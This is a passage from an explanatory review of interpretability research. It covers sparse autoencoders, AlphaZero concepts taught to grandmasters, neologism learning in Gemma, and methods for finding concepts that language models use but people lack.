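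Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in an online exchange that this does not test how well SAEs decompose activations, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. Another commenter there suggested that the model might use a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which almost always agrees with the benchmark's labels. An SAE could find that concept and still perform worse than a probe, because the probe is trained on the human labels. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that harmful intent is not a simple function of the model's basic concepts.

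The results are therefore stronger evidence about how useful SAEs are than about whether their latents are the network's own concepts. The commenter's proposed test would be more relevant to the second question. It would use the latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people label the prompt. If the latents predicted refusals better than they predicted the benchmark's labels, that would suggest they track a machine concept close but not identical to the human one.

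### Known concepts, unknown concepts and newer methods

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers name the concept in advance. In those cases, researchers can train a probe if they have labelled examples, or simply ask the model if they want it to mention the concept. Unlike these methods, SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, and they have done well on tasks where the goal is to discover concepts, such as finding what makes some news headlines attract more readers.

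Smith and colleagues found that an SAE latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so the probes' excellent scores are partly due to the SAE. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find similar accidental patterns, and that adding SAEs to a set of other classifiers did not consistently improve detection.

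If a discovered concept predicts which headlines people read, that is a finding about headlines and readers. Attributing the concept to the network still requires an intervention.

Some newer methods build parts from the network's own neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, arrange an MLP's activations in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each word-piece, and approximate it as

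A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z defines a group of neurons by giving every neuron a weight, which is zero for most of them. Y lists how strongly each group is active on each word-piece and contains no negative numbers. Like an SAE, the method needs no labels, but each part is a combination of the network's existing neurons.

In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered better than SAE latents and difference in means, and detected concepts about as well as large published SAEs. This suggests that the weak steering of earlier SAEs does not reflect a limit of unsupervised methods in general. But the test was easier than AxBench, because the models only had to continue the words "I think that" rather than follow an instruction, and each group's score came from its best combination of strength and direction.

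### Stand-ins that give the right answers

Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for a network, such as an SAE's reconstructions or the replacement model behind an attribution graph. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of these stand-ins among the field's open problems. A stand-in can reproduce the network's outputs by a different mechanism, and an accurate description of that mechanism would then be wrong about the network.

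A table listing the answer to each of the 456,976 possible inputs (four letters, with 26 options each) would always agree with a perfect pairs network, so comparing outputs could not distinguish the two. But the table has no variable for "the first pair matches", so an interchange would have nothing to copy.

When Makelov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions from ordinary SAEs trained on the task, GPT-2 still performed it well. Yet editing those SAEs' latents gave poor control over the answer. The reconstructions preserved the information needed for the task, but the latents did not separate it into the variables that the edits were meant to change.

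Interventions on the original network can expose such a mismatch, provided that the alignment map isn't itself performing the computation credited to the network. But they cover only the inputs and changes that someone tries. A stand-in fitted to ordinary text could agree with the network in every such test and still differ from it on a new jailbreak, where an accurate account of the mechanism would matter most.

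## Concepts that people did not already have

If a network uses a concept that nobody has, people might still be able to learn it. The frequency with which people can learn such concepts bears on the conjecture that networks have few important alien concepts, since a concept is alien only if people can't translate it in practice. Chess is a good way to test this because players have developed its concepts over centuries, programs have long played better than any person, and researchers can compare a player's moves with a program's.

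AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without data from human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. A network can therefore learn human concepts without human data, at least in a game with fixed rules. However, the probes could not have found a concept that no player had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

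### Finding and filtering candidates

Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones from the same search. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present in the activations along that line of play. They therefore looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the worse continuation. Suppose the preferred line has activations (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and the worse line has (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) works, because the first number is higher on the preferred line at both steps. Among the directions that worked, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions that use few neurons. (A direction made up of zeros satisfies the inequality trivially, so a usable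 version also needs a minimum gap.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for advanced concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move. It then put the candidate concepts through two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, the researchers collected chess positions that fitted its direction. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. For the concepts they report, the earlier versions improved much more with this training than with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed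 97.6% of the candidates.

To filter for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They kept a candidate only if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

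A concept could pass the novelty filter even if some players already know it. Grandmasters might know a plan but rarely get to use it, for example because their opponents avoid the positions that allow it.

### Teaching grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They first solved a set of puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no names or explanations for the concepts behind them. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

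| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But if each concept counts as one observation, those counts and the net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

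The grandmaster study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's continuations from random positions before taking the final test. The researchers made this comparison only for the student networks, and they describe the human study as a proof of concept.

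In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without that weakness, White would be losing. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new to the grandmaster, who went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

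It is less clear whether the puzzles for this concept share a single idea. Schut and colleagues say the link between them is not obvious, and they tried to clarify it by relating AlphaZero's concepts to familiar ones such as control of space. The grandmasters could apply something they had learned to new positions, but nobody asked them to sort mixed puzzles by concept, which would have been a better test of whether they had learned separate categories.

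The study used only standard chess, as *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out. That paper analyses a different network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops towards amateur level when the pieces start in shuffled positions. A concept that looks general in a chess network may therefore depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces.

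An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), described AlphaZero's additional knowledge as "not beyond human grasp". The results support this only for concepts that passed the filters. The candidates that failed the teachability filter probably included noise, ideas that applied to a single position, and concepts that earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned. But the filter would also have removed any concept that AlphaZero used but another network could not learn from a small set of examples. Such concepts may be among the hardest for people to learn, so the study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people can grasp.

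### New words for machine concepts

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that astonished commentators, move 37 of the second game. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human players have since improved by learning from the unconventional moves of such programs. But someone can copy a move without having the concept behind it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understands the general idea that led to move 37, and argue that people need new words for such ideas.

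Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words partly because familiar labels encourage confirmation bias. If researchers call a neuron that roughly tracks sentiment a "sentiment neuron", they may forget that what it tracks could differ from the human concept. A new word would make this easier to remember. They accept that existing words could probably describe any concept at length, but people can't easily build on a long description. For example, we couldn't form "houseboat" if we had only a paragraph describing a house instead of the word "house".

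They create a new word for a language model as follows:

1. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding.
2. They put the word in prompts and pair each prompt with two responses, one that shows the intended concept and one that does not.
3. They adjust only the embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first kind of response. The other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

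In two of their three experiments, researchers taught human concepts to Google's Gemma model. For example, when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, but a new word for "diverse" made its guesses vary much more.

In the third experiment, Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused and implied that the recipe might be unsafe. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, so the word reflected something about its standards. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and the researchers had defined the concept themselves as whatever Gemma scores highly.

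Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts and also asked the model, Gemma 3 4B, what the new words meant. They collected synonyms from Gemma and had another model condense its answers to 12 questions into a longer description. They then replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. In these results, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples:

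| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's descriptions of the new words were notably useful, given that its training on those words included no descriptions. But a description can produce the right behaviour without giving the right meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with things like a random word or a string of characters. Following it made answers even worse than the training examples, but most people would not define a wrong answer that way.

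Some synonyms looked odd to people but worked on the models. As a synonym for the single-sentence word, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of a second Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The models were using an unexpected word for brevity, which everyone understands, so the concept was not alien.

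One new word in these experiments referred to responses that Gemini would assign a higher probability. This was the closest the experiments came to a concept that people lack, because people can define the property but would struggle to recognise it by reading. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. This shows that Gemma learned the word, but the researchers did not test whether people could learn the concept from it.

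Later work also uses new words mainly to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats them as a way to steer a model while training few parameters. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), researchers train a word to stand for an unwanted trait, include that word in the prompt during further training, and remove it before anyone uses the model.

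### Conflicts among familiar concepts

People can coin a word for a missing concept only if they notice that something is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for contradictions among the concepts already on a list to find such gaps.

Suppose people who believe the Earth is flat describe every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. They expect one distance to rise as the other falls. On a globe with a radius of 1, someone at the equator is 1.57 from each pole, measured along the surface. Halfway to the centre, both distances are 0.79, measured along a sphere half the size. Without the concept of depth, these people cannot explain why both distances fell.

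To detect such a conflict in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions for two listed concepts, a and b, with the direction of an SAE latent, j. If s is the similarity between two directions, from −1 to 1, the three are frustrated when

sign(s_ab) ≠ sign(s_aj × s_bj)

The two distances have a negative similarity with each other. Depth has a negative similarity with each of them, so the product of its two similarities is positive and the signs conflict. The size of this product measures the conflict, so similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 would give 0.30. Each pair of concepts gets the score of the latent that conflicts with it most.

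Ordinary cosine similarity did not work well for this, so Parisini and colleagues gave more weight to directions that affect a classifier's answer in borderline cases. In 50 simulations, the weighted score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while the ordinary score did not distinguish them.

The researchers also tested the method on 28,000 news headlines labelled for sarcasm. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but both rose with intensity. The conflict between the two was greater when the researchers left intensity off the list of concepts. A test on distinguishing photographs of gulls from terns gave a similar result. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488).

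In all these tests, the researchers knew which concept was missing because they had left it out. With an unknown concept, the score would identify a conflicting latent but not what that latent represented. Some conflict is also likely by chance, since the signs for three unrelated directions disagree about half the time and the score uses the worst case among many latents. The method would also miss a concept that was unrelated to the listed ones or reinforced their usual relationship. However, it doesn't require a word for the missing concept, so it could point to an unfamiliar one.

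### Studying a part without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues propose studying unfamiliar parts without waiting for someone to describe them. They consider a part a candidate if researchers can find it again across a defined range of inputs, changing it has reproducible effects, and attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results even though the part is stable.

A part's effects may also be unfamiliar. For example, a part might raise the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a response both contain the letter "a". A search over many parts and possible effects would turn up some striking pairs by chance, so Pierucci and colleagues recommend choosing a pair on one set of data and testing it on another. They also recommend comparing the part with random directions and checking that an intervention hasn't simply made the text less fluent. Researchers could then map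 which other parts are close to this part and what changes it.

Research on smell is a partial precedent for using a neural network's map without naming its dimensions. Many smells are hard to put into words, but a network has mapped odorous molecules in a way that preserves how their smells relate to one another. The same map also predicts how distantly related animal species respond to odors.

This approach could also help with safety. If a part reliably contributed to harmful actions, developers could monitor or suppress it before they understood it. But meeting the three criteria would not make the part an alien concept.

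### Alien concept, bad part or missing description

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a part that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" loosely describes all four, but the model might be using a more precise distinction that people lack.

The part might also be badly chosen. An SAE could have merged several variables that the model uses separately, as with "blue square". The merged latent could still meet all three criteria by recurring across inputs, changing the output and being hard to describe. Smooth effects would not rule this out. Pierucci and colleagues describe moving a model's activations gradually from "love" to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and observing reproducible changes along the way. But a network's output usually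 varies continuously with its activations, so a path between almost any two influential directions could produce such changes. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a midpoint matters only if the model uses it.

Zhang and colleagues define concepts as sets of inputs, so they regard a neuron as polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. But by that definition, a jumble of unrelated inputs is as much a concept as a distinction that the model uses. To tell a jumble from a distinction the model uses, researchers could group the part's activations by their effects on later layers, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. If treating the musical and legal cases as separate variables predicted those effects better, the part would probably be a mixture. Finding that the two cases take separate routes through the network would not be enough to show that it is a mixture, because a network can use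 one variable for several purposes.

People and models may also fail to describe a part because nobody has thought of the right description, so their failure does not show that none exists. In a network trained on modular addition, for example, a part can look arbitrary until someone tries describing it with a cosine.

People might also learn a distinction without being able to describe it. Researchers could show them examples, give feedback and test them on new cases. Correct answers on the new cases would show that people can learn the concept. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the teaching might have been poor or too short.

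Another network could provide a useful comparison. If it learned the distinction from a few examples much faster than it learned an arbitrary grouping of the same inputs, the distinction would probably be a real regularity. Schut and colleagues used a test like this to discard candidates, but it could also help to find alien concepts. These are the results that each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Another network learns it quickly | Splitting it predicts its effects better | People learn it with training |
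|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen part | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Concept without a description yet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alien concept | Yes | No | No, even with long training |

The grandmasters did not improve on five concepts, all of which had already passed the test with a student network. This is weak evidence that people cannot learn those concepts. With only about four puzzles before and four after for each concept, chance could easily explain the results. The student may also have learned the concepts easily because it had the same design as AlphaZero.

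### Why the concepts found so far look familiar

Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of known alien concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. Networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet the published findings look familiar. They attribute this to researchers mostly using methods that favour familiar concepts.

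The bias toward familiar concepts could be large. Suppose a network has 10,000 concepts, half of them familiar to people, and researchers find and report 80% of the familiar ones but only 5% of the others. They would publish 4,000 familiar concepts and 250 unfamiliar ones, so 94% of the published concepts would be familiar. If only a fifth of the network's concepts were familiar, 80% of the published ones still would be. We cannot calculate the true share from the published share without knowing both reporting rates.

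Probes cannot detect concepts that nobody has thought of. SAEs can detect some, but researchers often use "unknown" in a narrower sense. Peng and colleagues, for instance, define a concept by its description in ordinary language, so the SAEs in their examples find concepts that people can name but did not know were relevant.

Studies that count the parts they could not explain are less vulnerable to this bias. Cammarata's audit left a few neuron poles unexplained, while the raters in Mahner, Roth and colleagues' study could not name most of the least shared dimensions in vision models. These results are hard to compare because the parts, the describers and the standards for a good description all differed. But they show that researchers have found many parts without labels, so the published findings are not as consistently familiar as the comparison with the Fermi paradox suggests. Some of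 those parts may still turn out to match familiar concepts, as the cat-and-car neuron apparently did once someone described it by shape.
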